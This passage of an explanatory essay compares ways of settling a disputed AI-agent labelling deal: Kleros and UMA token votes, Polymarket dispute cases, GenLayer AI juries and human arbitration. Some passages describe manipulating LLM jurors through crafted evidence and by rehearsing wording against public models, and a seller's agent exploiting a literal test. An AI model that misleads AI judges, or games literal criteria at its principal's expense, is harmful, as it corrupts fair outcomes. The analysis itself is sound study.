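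Kleros has argued that its rulings fit this framework. Hochgürtel disagrees, because an arbitrator must seek the answer best justified by the law and evidence, while a token juror earns money for predicting a vote. Kleros jurors also do not deliberate together or issue shared reasons. Their anonymity creates a practical difficulty. Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025) explains that in Mexico, for instance, a party seeking enforcement has to file an authenticated award and the arbitration agreement. A tally of votes on a blockchain is not obviously an award.

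One Mexican landlord avoided these problems by using a human arbitrator as well. According to Virues, in *How to Enforce Blockchain Dispute Resolution in Court?*, an account on Kleros's own blog, the parties to a lease agreed in September 2020 to appoint an arbitrator who would refer the substance of any dispute to Kleros. Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox* gives the later dates:

- On 3 November 2020, the arbitrator referred the dispute to Kleros.
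- On 23 November, Kleros returned the decision of three jurors, who had found for the landlord.
- On 27 November, the arbitrator issued a signed award in Guadalajara that adopted their decision.
- On 28 May 2021, a Mexican court granted enforcement.

The court enforced the arbitrator's award, not the jurors' vote. The award described the Kleros process in its account of the procedure but did not mention it in the operative part, which sets out what the arbitrator ordered. A lawyer commenting on the article suspected that the tenant had not resisted enforcement, in which case the judge may never have heard an argument against using Kleros.

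The case also did not test the New York Convention. Global Law Experts explains that Mexico's Commercial Code governs awards made in Mexico, while the Convention governs awards made elsewhere. The landlord would have needed the Convention only to pursue the tenant's assets abroad.

The same method could work across borders, but the parties would have to follow their clause exactly. Yearbook Commercial Arbitration's *Spain 2026-3* (2026) reports that a Spanish court refused to recognise an award made in Mexico City because one party had been left out of negotiations that the contract required before arbitration. The lease also left it unclear whether the arbitrator had to adopt the jurors' decision or could treat it like an expert's opinion. If he had to adopt a decision he thought unfair, he would hardly be judging the case, but letting him ignore it could deprive the parties of the jury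 they chose. It would be safer to let the arbitrator reject the jurors' decision only for stated reasons, such as bribery or a party having had no chance to respond.

### A token jury for the labelling deal

The buyer cannot take the labelling deal to Kleros without the seller's consent, because the two agents never agreed to use it. The seller already has the $12,000, so it has little reason to agree now.

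Suppose instead that the agents had named Kleros and the escrow had held the money for a week after the oracle's report. The result would probably depend on the question the agents had written for the jurors. If it were "Did the labels score at least 95% on the agreed file?", the answer would clearly be yes and the seller would win. If it were "Did the seller deliver 10,000 labelled images?", the jurors could consider what the test was for, and the General Court's policy would then help the buyer.

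The buyer should also make its case easy to see, for example by showing the jurors 100 images chosen at random from outside the test file. About 40 would have wrong labels. A juror needs no legal training to notice a bicycle labelled "car", and can expect the other jurors to notice it too.

If the list of outcomes let jurors choose only a full refund or nothing, they could not choose the price reduction of about $4,180 that a court might award for breach. Adding that amount as a third option would help, but adding several similar amounts could split the votes of jurors who favoured a partial refund and let another outcome win.

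Finally, the stakes in the chosen court have to suit a $12,000 case. Schuh advises using a token jury only when the dispute is worth less than the cost of buying or bribing a majority. With the $10 fees and $20 deposits used above, a seller who bribed jurors through three appeals and narrowly lost would owe $1,240, about a tenth of what it stood to keep. The parties would need a court with much larger deposits, and the buyer would have to be able to afford appeals.

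## Settling facts by bond and token vote

Kleros calls on jurors whenever two sides disagree. An optimistic oracle is designed to avoid most votes. It accepts a proposed answer unless someone posts a bond to dispute it, and token holders vote only if that happens. The best-known optimistic oracle is run by UMA, a protocol on Ethereum, and its most visible customer is Polymarket, a prediction market. Traders on Polymarket buy shares in an outcome, such as a candidate winning an election. Each share pays $1 if the outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't, so someone has to establish what happened.

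Polymarket's disputes are probably the best public record of how token holders choose between the wording of a rule and what most people would take it to mean. Anyone can inspect the rules, the trading and the votes, which is rare in commercial arbitration.

### From proposal to vote

Every market has written rules that name a source of information, an end date and the treatment of unusual cases. The rules prevail over the market's title. As of late November 2026, Polymarket describes the process as follows:

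1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer is final.
3. A dispute starts a second round, with a new proposal and a new window.
4. If someone disputes the second answer as well, the two sides present evidence in UMA's online chat channels for 24 to 48 hours.
5. UMA's token holders vote, which takes about 48 hours.

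An undisputed question takes about two hours to settle, and one that goes to a vote takes four to six days. Voters submit coded votes in the first 24 hours and reveal them in the next 24, according to Polymarket Guide's *Voting*.

Anyone who has staked UMA's token can vote in every dispute, with a weight equal to their stake. Under the rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, holders earn a fixed reward for staking, however they vote. They lose 0.1% of their stake for each vote they miss or cast for a losing answer, and the holders who chose the winning answer share the tokens lost. An answer wins only if holders cast at least five million tokens in the vote and holders of 65% of all staked tokens agree on it. Otherwise the question moves to the next round, and after four failed rounds anyone can delete it. Losing traders cannot appeal to a larger panel.

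### When a challenge pays

Suppose a trader thinks a proposed answer is false. She posts a bond *B* and has a chance *p* of winning the dispute. She also holds shares that will pay *W* if she wins and nothing if she loses. If the winner takes the loser's whole bond, which is how Sui's *Resolution Patterns* describes the standard design, a challenge pays when

*p*(*B* + *W*) > (1 − *p*)*B*, or *p* > *B* / (2*B* + *W*).

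To force a vote, somebody has to dispute both proposals. A trader who acts alone may therefore need two bonds, or $1,500.

| Value of the challenger's shares if she wins | Chance of winning needed with one bond | With two bonds |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 50% |
| $1,000 | 30% | 37.5% |
| $10,000 | 6.5% | 11.5% |

If the winner received only half of the loser's bond, a challenger with no shares would need a two-thirds chance of winning to break even. Outsiders therefore challenge only when fairly confident, while someone with $10,000 at stake will challenge almost anything.

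Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* lists a $2 reward for a proposer whose answer is correct and unchallenged. A proposer who loses $750 for every error has to be right more than 99.7% of the time to break even.

But a dishonest proposer can make far more than $2 by betting on the false answer. Once the true result is known, shares in the losing outcome may sell for a cent. Someone could buy 10,000 of them for $100 and propose the false answer, risking $850 including the bond to gain about $9,900. On average, this is profitable if the false answer has more than an 8% chance of being accepted. The bond is far too small to prevent this, so the system depends on other traders watching for false proposals.

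The design assumes someone is available to dispute a wrong proposal, as Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* explains, but sometimes nobody does. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky 'suit' market* reports that in July 2025 a $217,000 market on a baseball game between the Houston Astros and the Los Angeles Dodgers paid out to people who had bet on the Dodgers, although the Astros had won 18–1. The result needed no interpretation, and one person checking the score within two hours would have been enough to catch the error.

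### Most questions settle quietly

The strongest point in UMA's favour is that proposals are rarely disputed. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed Polymarket's on-chain record up to the end of November 2025 and counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, or about 1%. Only 253 of the disputes concerned a second or later proposal. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports a similar dispute rate for UMA, about 1.5%.

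Many disputes are also routine. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,323 of UMA's votes up to June 2026. In 54% of them, voters decided that it was too early to answer. Another 25% ended in Yes, 19% in No and 2% in "unknown". The challenger was presumably right in most of the "too early" cases, since a premature proposal is wrong even if later events confirm it. For the rest, the published totals do not show how often voters overturned the proposed answer.

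Nechepurenko reports that, on the newest version of Polymarket's system, the first proposal matched the final result for between 99.8% and 99.9% of questions settled in the three months from September 2025. This high rate doesn't measure accuracy, because an error that nobody challenges becomes the final result and counts as a match, as the Dodgers' victory would have done.

Dispute rates are also low partly because people bet on things like sports scores and election winners, which usually have an obvious answer. The disputed 1% contains the questions that resemble a disagreement about a contract, and these can involve a lot of money. In April 2026, UMA votes settled 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume, up from 79 contracts six months earlier, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes*.

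### Whether President Zelensky wore a suit

Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, had worn military-style clothes since Russia's invasion in 2022. In 2025 Polymarket offered a market on whether he would be photographed or filmed in a suit before July. The market's rules made a consensus of credible reporting the source for the answer but did not define a suit.

On 24 June he appeared in Europe in a black jacket and matching trousers. Someone proposed Yes, and others challenged it.

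The case for Yes rested on the rule. If the test was what credible outlets reported, the voters did not need to decide for themselves whether the outfit was a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* reports that the BBC, Reuters and a Polymarket account on X all called it one. Bankless adds PBS and *The New York Times*.

The case for No was that the outfit was too unconventional to be a suit, and that voters had already ruled that way. In May, Zelensky wore something similar to a meeting in Rome during an identical market, which resolved to No. Anyone who bought No shares in June could reasonably have relied on that result.

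Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports three votes by the token holders. In the disputes of 25 and 30 June, about 93% and 94% of the voting power went to "no suit yet", which kept the market open. In the dispute of 4 July, after the deadline, 93% went to No. The market closed on 8 July with a total volume of $242 million.

That volume overstates what people stood to win or lose, because it counts a share again each time someone resells it. It was about $58 million when The Defiant first wrote about the dispute, and it grew enormously as the argument continued. Zelensky had already worn the clothes when that article appeared, so much of the later trading was effectively a bet on how the token holders would vote.

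Critics suspected that a few large holders had decided the result. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the ten largest voters held about 6.5 million tokens, roughly 30% of the average turnout. That is a large share, but it cannot explain a 93% majority by itself. If all ten voted No, about 90% of the remaining votes were also No. Smaller holders may have agreed with them, or may have expected No to win and wanted to avoid the penalty, and the vote totals would be the same in both cases.

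The voters probably got this one wrong. The rule was to follow credible reporting, and most of that reporting used the word "suit". But their answer was not absurd, and it was consistent with the one they had given in May. A better rule would have specified in advance what counted.

Polymarket then took more control of the early steps. In August 2025 UMA introduced a version of its oracle that lets Polymarket set the bond, the length of the window and who may propose answers, as Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket's Response* describes. Polymarket's instructions still say that anyone can propose, while UMA's documentation describes a list of approved proposers, and Nechepurenko could not establish which rule applied to each past request. The most active address in each month made 66% of the proposals under the new version in September 2025 and 45% in November. An approved list should reduce careless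 and premature proposals, but it does nothing about disputes like the one over the suit, because the same token holders still vote.

### A minerals deal that did not yet exist

Three months earlier, the voters had made a clearer mistake. Traders had exchanged about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. In March, someone proposed Yes as the answer. Others challenged the proposal, and the token holders voted for Yes.

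Liu and colleagues point out that no qualifying agreement existed. The best argument for Yes was that officials in Kyiv had said in late February that the two sides had settled the terms. But the signing then collapsed in public, and the governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. By the ordinary meaning of the question, the right answer was "not yet" in March and No at the deadline.

*Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* blames the attack on the owner of a wallet called BornTooLate.Eth, who had become one of the five largest stakers. Reports at the time put one holder's share at about a quarter of the votes. That is not a majority, so others must have voted the same way. One explanation, from *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, is that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth when large holders openly back a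 wrong answer early on. Concealing votes does not prevent this if holders can announce their intentions in a chat room.

Polymarket called the episode unprecedented but did not compensate the losing traders. According to Polymarket Guide, neither Polymarket nor UMA had ever refunded anyone over a disputed proposal.

Polymarket can publish a clarification of a market's rules after trading has begun, as long as it does not change the question's basic intent. On 8 May 2025, UMA began displaying these clarifications in its voters' application so that they would all see the same information. This was a sensible change, but voters who ignore the facts can also ignore a clarification. Clarifications are also uncommon. Nechepurenko found that question creators had issued 1,549, affecting 1,350 of about 185,000 questions.

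The two cases are evidence of different problems, although they are often cited together as proof that token voting fails. In the suit market, reasonable people disagreed about a vague term. The minerals market produced a false answer even though its question was clear enough, so better drafting would not have helped much.

### "Permanent" peace and a late disclosure

In June 2026 Polymarket had a market on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. The rules required an agreement that stated hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or otherwise clearly signalled a "lasting end to hostilities". Just before the deadline, the two governments announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

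Polymarket traders disagreed about whether an interim Iran agreement could count as a permanent peace deal. Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) reports that the platform had hosted more than $345 million of trading on whether and when a deal would come, including more than $120 million on the 15 June contract. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* reports that over 99% of the voting power had backed Yes while voting was still open. Traders soon priced Yes at 100%.

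UMA's voters read "suit" narrowly and "permanent" broadly. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they give a party little basis for predicting whether the voters will follow a question's exact wording or a looser sense of what it was about.

Another market asked traders to predict whether the company Strategy would sell any of its bitcoin in May. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* puts the market at $85 million. Strategy sold some before the deadline but disclosed the sale only afterwards, so the outcome depended on whether the rules required only the sale or also public evidence of it by then. The ruling was No, and traders sued Polymarket over it. In July 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported a new lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's method of finding the truth is open to manipulation.

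### Who votes, and what they stand to gain

A few wallets control a large share of the votes, though estimates vary. *SoK* found in 2025 that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and that 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a vote on their own. Outlook Money reports that nine wallets cast about half of the votes in Polymarket disputes over three years. Concentration could be even higher, because one person can own several wallets.

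Many voters also bet. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) recounts a May 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found that about one dispute in five had at least one voter with money on the result. Barron's (2026) found a much higher share in a random sample of 50 disputes from a four-month period. In 36 of them, voters had live bets on the market, and those voters sided with their own bets every time.

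The two investigations presumably used different periods and methods, so the true share is uncertain. The perfect match also doesn't prove that the bets determined the votes, since someone who honestly believes the answer is No will bet on No and vote for it. But a judge with money on a case would have to step aside even if his opinion were sincere, and UMA's voting process has no such rule.

A token holder with $1 million staked loses only $1,000 for backing a losing answer. If a dishonest majority wins, its members lose nothing and collect from the honest minority. The damage to the value of their own tokens is supposed to deter them. Liu and colleagues tested whether enough value was at stake to do this. They measured the possible gain by the money outstanding in each market when the dispute began, which is a better measure than trading volume. In 24 of the 3,029 disputed markets with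 usable data, the possible gain was larger than the stake needed to control the vote.

In theory, this is mildly reassuring about the other 99%, because an attacker would need to hold a very large stake and risk ruining its price for a gain that would usually be small. But the calculation assumes that the attacker must supply the whole majority, and in the minerals vote other holders joined in.

### If the operator decides

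Staff at Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, settle its markets by gathering the evidence and applying the exchange's rulebook. Liu and colleagues compare this design with UMA's. An operator like Kalshi can handle any kind of question and correct both honest errors and attempted manipulation, but its staff have to attend to every market. UMA leaves routine questions to outsiders who work for small rewards.

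An operator that settled disputes itself would almost certainly have avoided the minerals result, since one competent employee could have seen there was no deal. It can also keep its rulings consistent, and a disappointed trader knows whom to sue. But the rulings then depend on the operator's honesty and judgement. Because it wrote the ambiguous rule, it may be tempted to choose the answer that embarrasses it least. Traders who lost money on the suit market would probably have been just as angry with a Kalshi employee.

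Liu and colleagues propose a compromise in which token holders vote first and anyone can then pay to take the case to a trusted reviewer, who can confiscate the stakes of those who voted for a false answer. The threat of review should discourage attacks like the one on the minerals market. Liu and colleagues concede that it would not work for ambiguous questions, such as the one in the suit market, because a reviewer cannot fairly punish voters when there is no correct answer.

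Polymarket settles some markets without a vote or any need for interpretation. If the question is whether bitcoin rises during a given hour, a price feed supplies the starting and ending prices and a program compares them.

### UMA's voters and the labelling deal

The labelling deal used that kind of arithmetic, and the result was correct. Suppose the two agents had instead treated the oracle's report as a proposal that the buyer could dispute on Polymarket's terms.

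The cost would not have stopped the buyer from challenging. With $12,000 to recover and a $750 bond, a challenge is worth making if the buyer has more than about a 6% chance of winning, or 10% if it needs two bonds. The two-hour window probably would have stopped it, because the buyer discovered the bad labels only after checking the full set. A longer window would help, but a private deal lacks the crowd of traders who watch a large Polymarket question, so nobody else will catch a problem the buyer misses.

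As with Kleros, much would depend on the question the agents had written. If it concerned only the test file, the seller would win. If it was "Were at least 95% of all 10,000 labels correct?", the answer would be equally clear and the buyer would win. Voters could settle that question from a random sample if the parties had agreed on what makes a label correct. "Were the images properly labelled?" is much closer to the question about the suit. It is harder in one respect, because there would be no news reports about the labels and voters would have to judge their quality themselves.

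Token voters would have little reason to judge the image labels carefully. Their staking reward is the same whether they study the images or not, and a wrong vote costs 0.1% of their stake. Many would probably glance at the evidence and vote as they expected others to. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) warns that a small group can influence the result when participation is low. A dispute over image labels would be unlikely to attract much attention.

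Corrupt voting is less likely in a dispute over a small private deal than on a Polymarket question, because strangers have no bets on the deal and nobody would buy a large share of UMA's tokens to win $12,000. Careless voters are therefore a bigger risk to the buyer than corrupt ones.

Polymarket's questions also have only four possible outcomes: Yes, No, an even split and "too early". An even split would return $6,000 to the buyer, which is closer to the $4,180 that a court might award for breach than either a full refund or nothing. But the split is meant for questions whose answer is unknown, and voters who could see that 3,810 labels were wrong might not think it applied.

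## Sending the dispute to AI jurors or an arbitration body

Several companies want agents' disputes to go to an AI jury, a panel of language models that decides by vote. Token holders have little reason to study 10,000 image labels for strangers, but a language model can process whatever the parties send it at little cost. Arbitration bodies are more cautious, letting a model draft a decision but keeping a person responsible for it.

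### How GenLayer reaches a verdict

The most developed AI jury belongs to GenLayer, a blockchain project. On an ordinary blockchain, every computer runs the same program and must get the same result. Language models may answer the same question differently, so GenLayer's computers, called validators, vote:

1. A case goes to five validators running different models. One of them, the leader, proposes a result.
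2. The others work through the case separately and submit encrypted votes.
3. If a majority agrees, the network accepts the result and opens a period for appeals.
4. Anyone can appeal by posting a bond. The panel grows to 11, then to 23 after another appeal, and so on.
5. The result becomes permanent if nobody appeals in time, or after the last possible appeal.

Unchained's *How GenLayer Is Building a Court System for Disputes Between AI Agents* reports that the largest panel has 1,500 validators and that a verdict takes minutes. If the panel keeps roughly doubling with each appeal, the eighth appeal would require all 1,500.

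GenLayer's documentation is inconsistent about who hears an appeal. Its general description says a new panel does, while GenLayer's *Appeals Process* says new validators join the original ones. The difference could decide a case. If the original five validators all voted for the seller and did not change their minds, a buyer appealing to a combined panel of 11 would need the votes of all six new validators. If all 11 validators were new, the buyer would need votes from any six of them.

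GenLayer's main network had apparently not launched by September 2026, when Unchained's page still referred to a time when GenLayer would "go live". GenLayer had earlier planned to run two more test networks and then final security audits before the launch. The system made about 12,000 decisions a day in beta, but a decision can be any transaction that the validators vote on, including a contract's query about a web page. GenLayer does not appear to have published how many of these decisions concerned a disputed deal, or how often the validators were right.

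### Internet Court

On 10 July 2026, the GenLayer Foundation and its partners launched Internet Court, an open standard for disputes between agents. The standard links existing protocols for identity, negotiation, escrow and payment, then sends disputes to GenLayer, Kleros or UMA, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026).

Internet Court's *internetcourt* (2026) contains instructions for agents using a March 2026 test version, which ran on a test blockchain with play money. One party, A, creates an agreement with another, B, and puts money into escrow. The agreement includes a statement for the jury to evaluate, guidelines for doing so and rules on evidence. If A and B propose the same outcome, the contract pays accordingly. If they disagree, each submits evidence once, and the jury finds for A, for B or for neither.

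The instructions give "The delivered dataset contains at least 10,000 labeled examples with >95% accuracy" as an example of a good statement. That is almost the labelling deal, but a buyer who copied the sentence could lose its money. Party A wins if the evidence supports the statement, and a buyer that creates the agreement is party A, so it would win if the labels were good and lose if they were bad. The buyer would have to claim instead that the dataset did not meet the standard.

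The sample guidelines and the contract also treat unclear cases inconsistently. The guidelines tell jurors to lean towards "undetermined" when the evidence is ambiguous, and describe this as a result in which neither party prevails, but the contract then pays party A. A buyer who is party A would therefore gain from confusing the jury. The jury also can't order a price reduction, because the contract doesn't allow partial awards.

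These faults are in a test version and would be easy to fix, but an agent that follows the instructions literally could set up a deal that pays the wrong side.

### What a larger jury can correct

GenLayer justifies its design with a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If jurors err independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, then a majority is more likely to be right than any single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. GenLayer's summary mentions independence but omits the condition that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. As with token juries, a larger panel does worse if most jurors tend to be wrong.

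Suppose that each juror is right 80% of the time. To see what happens when jurors share some of their errors, let *s* be the chance that a case misleads all of them at once. In all other cases they err independently, with probability

*q* = (0.2 − *s*) / (1 − *s*).

The jury's accuracy is then

(1 − *s*) × *M*,

where *M* is the chance that a majority of independent jurors, each wrong with probability *q*, reaches the right answer. Since *M* cannot exceed 1, no jury can be right more often than 1 − *s*, no matter how many jurors it has. If the jurors share half of their errors, *s* is 0.1 and *q* is one in nine.

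| Jurors | All errors independent | Half of each juror's errors shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | Just under 90% |
| 23 | 99.9% | Just under 90% |

Even in the right-hand column, a panel of five is much better than one juror, but appeals become nearly useless. The panel is wrong in about 11% of cases. In about 10% of cases, all five jurors make the same mistake, and a larger panel of similar models would repeat it.

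Unanimous verdicts also become less reassuring when jurors share errors. When five independent jurors agree, they are wrong about one time in a thousand, but if half of their errors are shared, they are wrong about one time in six. A party that loses five to nil would probably give up, even though all five models might have misread the case.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Nobody knows the value of *s* for contract disputes, but models clearly do not err independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had three equally tempting wrong answers, models that erred independently would give the same one about a third of the time.

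The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err, so it is not an estimate of *s*. A jury deciding between a buyer and a seller has only one wrong answer to choose, so the important figure is how often models err on the same cases.

Kim and colleagues found that models with the same architecture or provider tended to make similar errors, so a jury drawn from different architectures and providers could be more independent. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs that make mistakes similar to their own* reports a similar trend in a study of more than 130 models, whose errors became more alike as their capabilities improved. Choosing better models may therefore make each juror more accurate but reduce the benefit of having them vote.

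*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, and found that a model acting as judge gives higher scores to models similar to itself. The study did not test contract disputes. But the parties' agents will write much of the evidence, so a seller whose agent runs on the same model as most of the jurors might have an advantage that neither side intended.

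Each GenLayer validator chooses its own model, as blocmates' *GenLayer* (2025) explains, so GenLayer does not entirely control how diverse its juries are. If validators earn more by voting with the majority, the safest choice is whichever model most other validators use, and a jury of five could then provide little more than one model's judgment.

### How models read a contract, and who writes what they read

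An AI jury may also favour strict readings of a contract. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to American federal judges. The judges were swayed by how sympathetic the defendant seemed and paid little attention to precedent, while the model did the opposite. Their later *Silicon Formalism* (2026) found that GPT-5 applied a legal rule far more consistently than human judges had. If models treat contracts this way, a seller that relies on the exact words of a test would do better before an AI jury than before many human adjudicators.

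Models that apply a clear rule consistently may still be inconsistent in deciding what a vague word means. In *Not Ready for the Bench*, Purushothama and colleagues (2025) asked models whether legal terms covered particular facts. Changing the format of the question could change the answer completely, and the models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. The models were older than those a jury would use now, but the result is a good reason for parties to agree on the exact question in advance, since someone writing it after a dispute arises could word it to get the answer they want.

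The parties also supply the evidence, so they can try to manipulate the jurors. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that models grading answers often accepted responses that contained no answer. Newer models resist manipulation better, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market. But a jury is an unusually attractive target because every juror reads the same submission, and a passage that misleads one model may mislead several. A party that finds such a passage raises *s* in the formula above.

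A seller's agent can also test a draft contract and a draft defence a thousand times on the same public models that serve as jurors, and keep the wording that wins most often. A seller cannot rehearse this way before the human arbitrator who will hear its case. The buyer's agent can rehearse with the models too, so the advantage goes to whoever has more disputes of the same kind, which will usually be the seller.

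Choosing jurors at random from models that the parties cannot identify in advance would make it harder for the parties to rehearse their arguments. Jurors could also receive a structured list of facts instead of the parties' own prose, but someone would have to decide which facts to include.

### Adding human arbitrators

Circle, the company behind the stablecoin USDC, plans to combine AI and human jurors. In an interview published on 17 October 2026, its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, described a project for Circle's Arc blockchain that would send disputed work to AI and human jurors or arbitrators before releasing payment. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* notes that he did not present it as a working service. He also didn't explain how the AI and human decisions would be combined. If a person reviews only the cases in which the models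 disagree, that person won't see the cases in which all the models make the same error.

A more detailed proposal is the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (Stone, 2026, *ADRP*), an individual draft published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF develops many of the internet's technical standards, but anyone can submit a draft to it. Stone's draft has no formal standing and will expire on 8 March 2027 unless Stone renews it. An earlier proposal of this kind, *ADP* (2025), was due to expire in April 2026.

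Stone separates disputes that a program can settle, such as a broken signature or an agent acting outside its mandate, from disputes about whether the work was good enough. The second group includes a category for work that is "formally compliant but unfit for principal's purpose". This is close to literal exploitation, which few other designs for agents' disputes name. The category only determines where the complaint goes, so arbitrators still have to decide whether a compliant seller should lose.

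The value of the deal determines who decides. An AI panel hears disputes over deals of up to $1,000, and human arbitrators hear larger ones. The labelling deal would therefore go to people, on these terms:

- The buyer has 14 days to file. The fee is 10% of the deal's value with a maximum of $1,000, so the buyer would pay $1,000.
- The arbitrators have 24 hours to rule. They may order a full payment, a full refund or a split.
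- They must look for earlier rulings on similar contracts and either follow them or explain the difference.
- Either side has 48 hours to appeal to a new panel of five, at one and a half times the original fee rate. There is no second appeal.

An agent may alert its principal to a problem, but only the principal may file a dispute. This limit is sensible because two agents could otherwise run up fees in a dispute neither company knew about.

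Stone's example is less convincing. An agent told to book a hotel in "Portland" books one in Maine, but the user meant Oregon. The arbitrators return $175 of the $250 to the user and leave the seller's side with $75 because the instruction was ambiguous. But the seller supplied the room that the agent booked, and a principal is normally responsible for its own agent's mistakes. The draft is also inconsistent about what happens when arbitrators miss their deadline. One passage gives the buyer an automatic refund, while another recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing a new panel. The second rule is better because the first would reward a buyer for causing delay.

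The American Arbitration Association already uses AI more narrowly. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator, initially for construction disputes that the parties are willing to have decided on documents alone. The model analyses the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the decision. The Association also has a Web3 panel, a list of human arbitrators with experience of blockchain disputes. The labelling deal would suit documents-only arbitration, since the important evidence is files and logs.

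Human review should catch some of the mistakes that a jury of models would share, but only if the reviewer does more than read a fluent draft and sign it. A useful test would be to give reviewers some drafts with deliberate errors and publish how many they catch.

### Whether an arbitrator has to be human

American law does not clearly require an arbitrator to be human. The Federal Arbitration Act refers to an "arbitrator" without defining the word. Congress obviously had people in mind when it passed the Act in 1925. Some of the grounds on which courts may set aside an award, such as corruption, are hard to apply to a model. French law, however, requires a natural person in domestic arbitration, and Dutch law also provides for natural persons as arbitrators.

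Stone's draft includes a signed "arbitration mandate", meant to serve as the written agreement that the American statute requires. He warns that following the protocol does not guarantee that a court will compel arbitration. *27 Institutions Back Internet Court for AI-Agent Disputes* (Le, 2026) likewise reports that Internet Court's legal standing is unresolved.

An AI verdict may not need to be an arbitral award, however. Two companies can agree that an escrow will pay whoever a panel of models chooses, just as they can agree that a surveyor's valuation will fix a price. Courts often enforce valuation agreements, although they may refuse if there was fraud or the expert answered the wrong question. The winner of an AI verdict would then have an ordinary contract claim, without the quicker enforcement that arbitration law provides, including enforcement abroad under the New York Convention.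 This difference matters mostly once the money has left escrow and reached the seller.

The Association's arrangement avoids most of these difficulties because a human arbitrator issues the award. A party could still object that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to a machine. A record of what the arbitrator checked and changed would help answer that objection.

### Four ways to decide a $12,000 dispute

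Comparisons with courts often start from an extreme case. GenLayer, for example, says that going to court costs $100,000 or more and takes 344 days on average. Spending that much to recover $12,000 would make no sense, but a claim of this size can often go to a small-claims court, where the parties may not need lawyers. British Columbia's small-claims court hears claims of up to 35,000 Canadian dollars, according to *Blockchain Based Crowdsourced Arbitration*. The limit is lower in many American states, and a judgment may be difficult to enforce against a seller abroad.

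The figure for human arbitration below assumes an arbitrator who charges $500 an hour and spends ten hours on the case.

| Forum | Cost | Time to a decision | Reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI jury (GenLayer) | Network fees, and a bond to appeal | Minutes once the evidence is in | A short text from the models | To larger panels of models |
| Stone's protocol | $1,000 fee, refundable to the winner; $240 for the arbitrators from the loser | A day after the evidence closes | Yes, with reference to earlier rulings | One, to a panel of five |
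| Human arbitration | About $5,000, plus administrative fees | Weeks to months | Usually, if the parties ask | Very limited |
| Court | A modest fee for a small claim; much more with lawyers | Months; 344 days for the average US civil case | Yes, though often brief for a small claim | Yes, within limits |

The buyer has less at stake than the $12,000 price, since a court might award it only about $4,180. If the parties split the arbitrator's $5,000 bill, the buyer pays $2,500 and needs a 60% chance of winning to break even. Under Stone's protocol, it would need only about a 25% chance. The 25% figure assumes that a winning buyer forfeits half of the filing fee, like the hotel guest in Stone's example who received a partial refund, and that a losing buyer forfeits the whole fee and pays the arbitrators.

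An AI jury could be worth using even if it made more mistakes than a person. In an all-or-nothing dispute over $12,000, an 11% chance of a wrong verdict costs the party who deserves to win $1,320 on average. That is less than half an arbitrator's bill, and the arbitrator will sometimes be wrong too. For a $200 dispute, the only realistic alternative to an AI jury is no hearing.

This argument assumes that errors fall on both sides roughly at random. If one side can learn which wording misleads the models, an error rate of 11% across all disputes could be much higher in cases where someone has tried to mislead them. The argument is therefore strong for small, varied disputes and weaker for a seller that uses the same contract thousands of times. Parties could reasonably let an AI jury decide first and allow one appeal to a human arbitrator, with the loser paying. Few people would appeal a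 small case, but an appeal could correct mistakes that a larger jury of models cannot.

### The labelling deal before each forum

Suppose the two agents had used Internet Court and kept the $12,000 in escrow. As with the token juries, the outcome would depend heavily on the wording of the question, so suppose also that the statement was about all 10,000 images.

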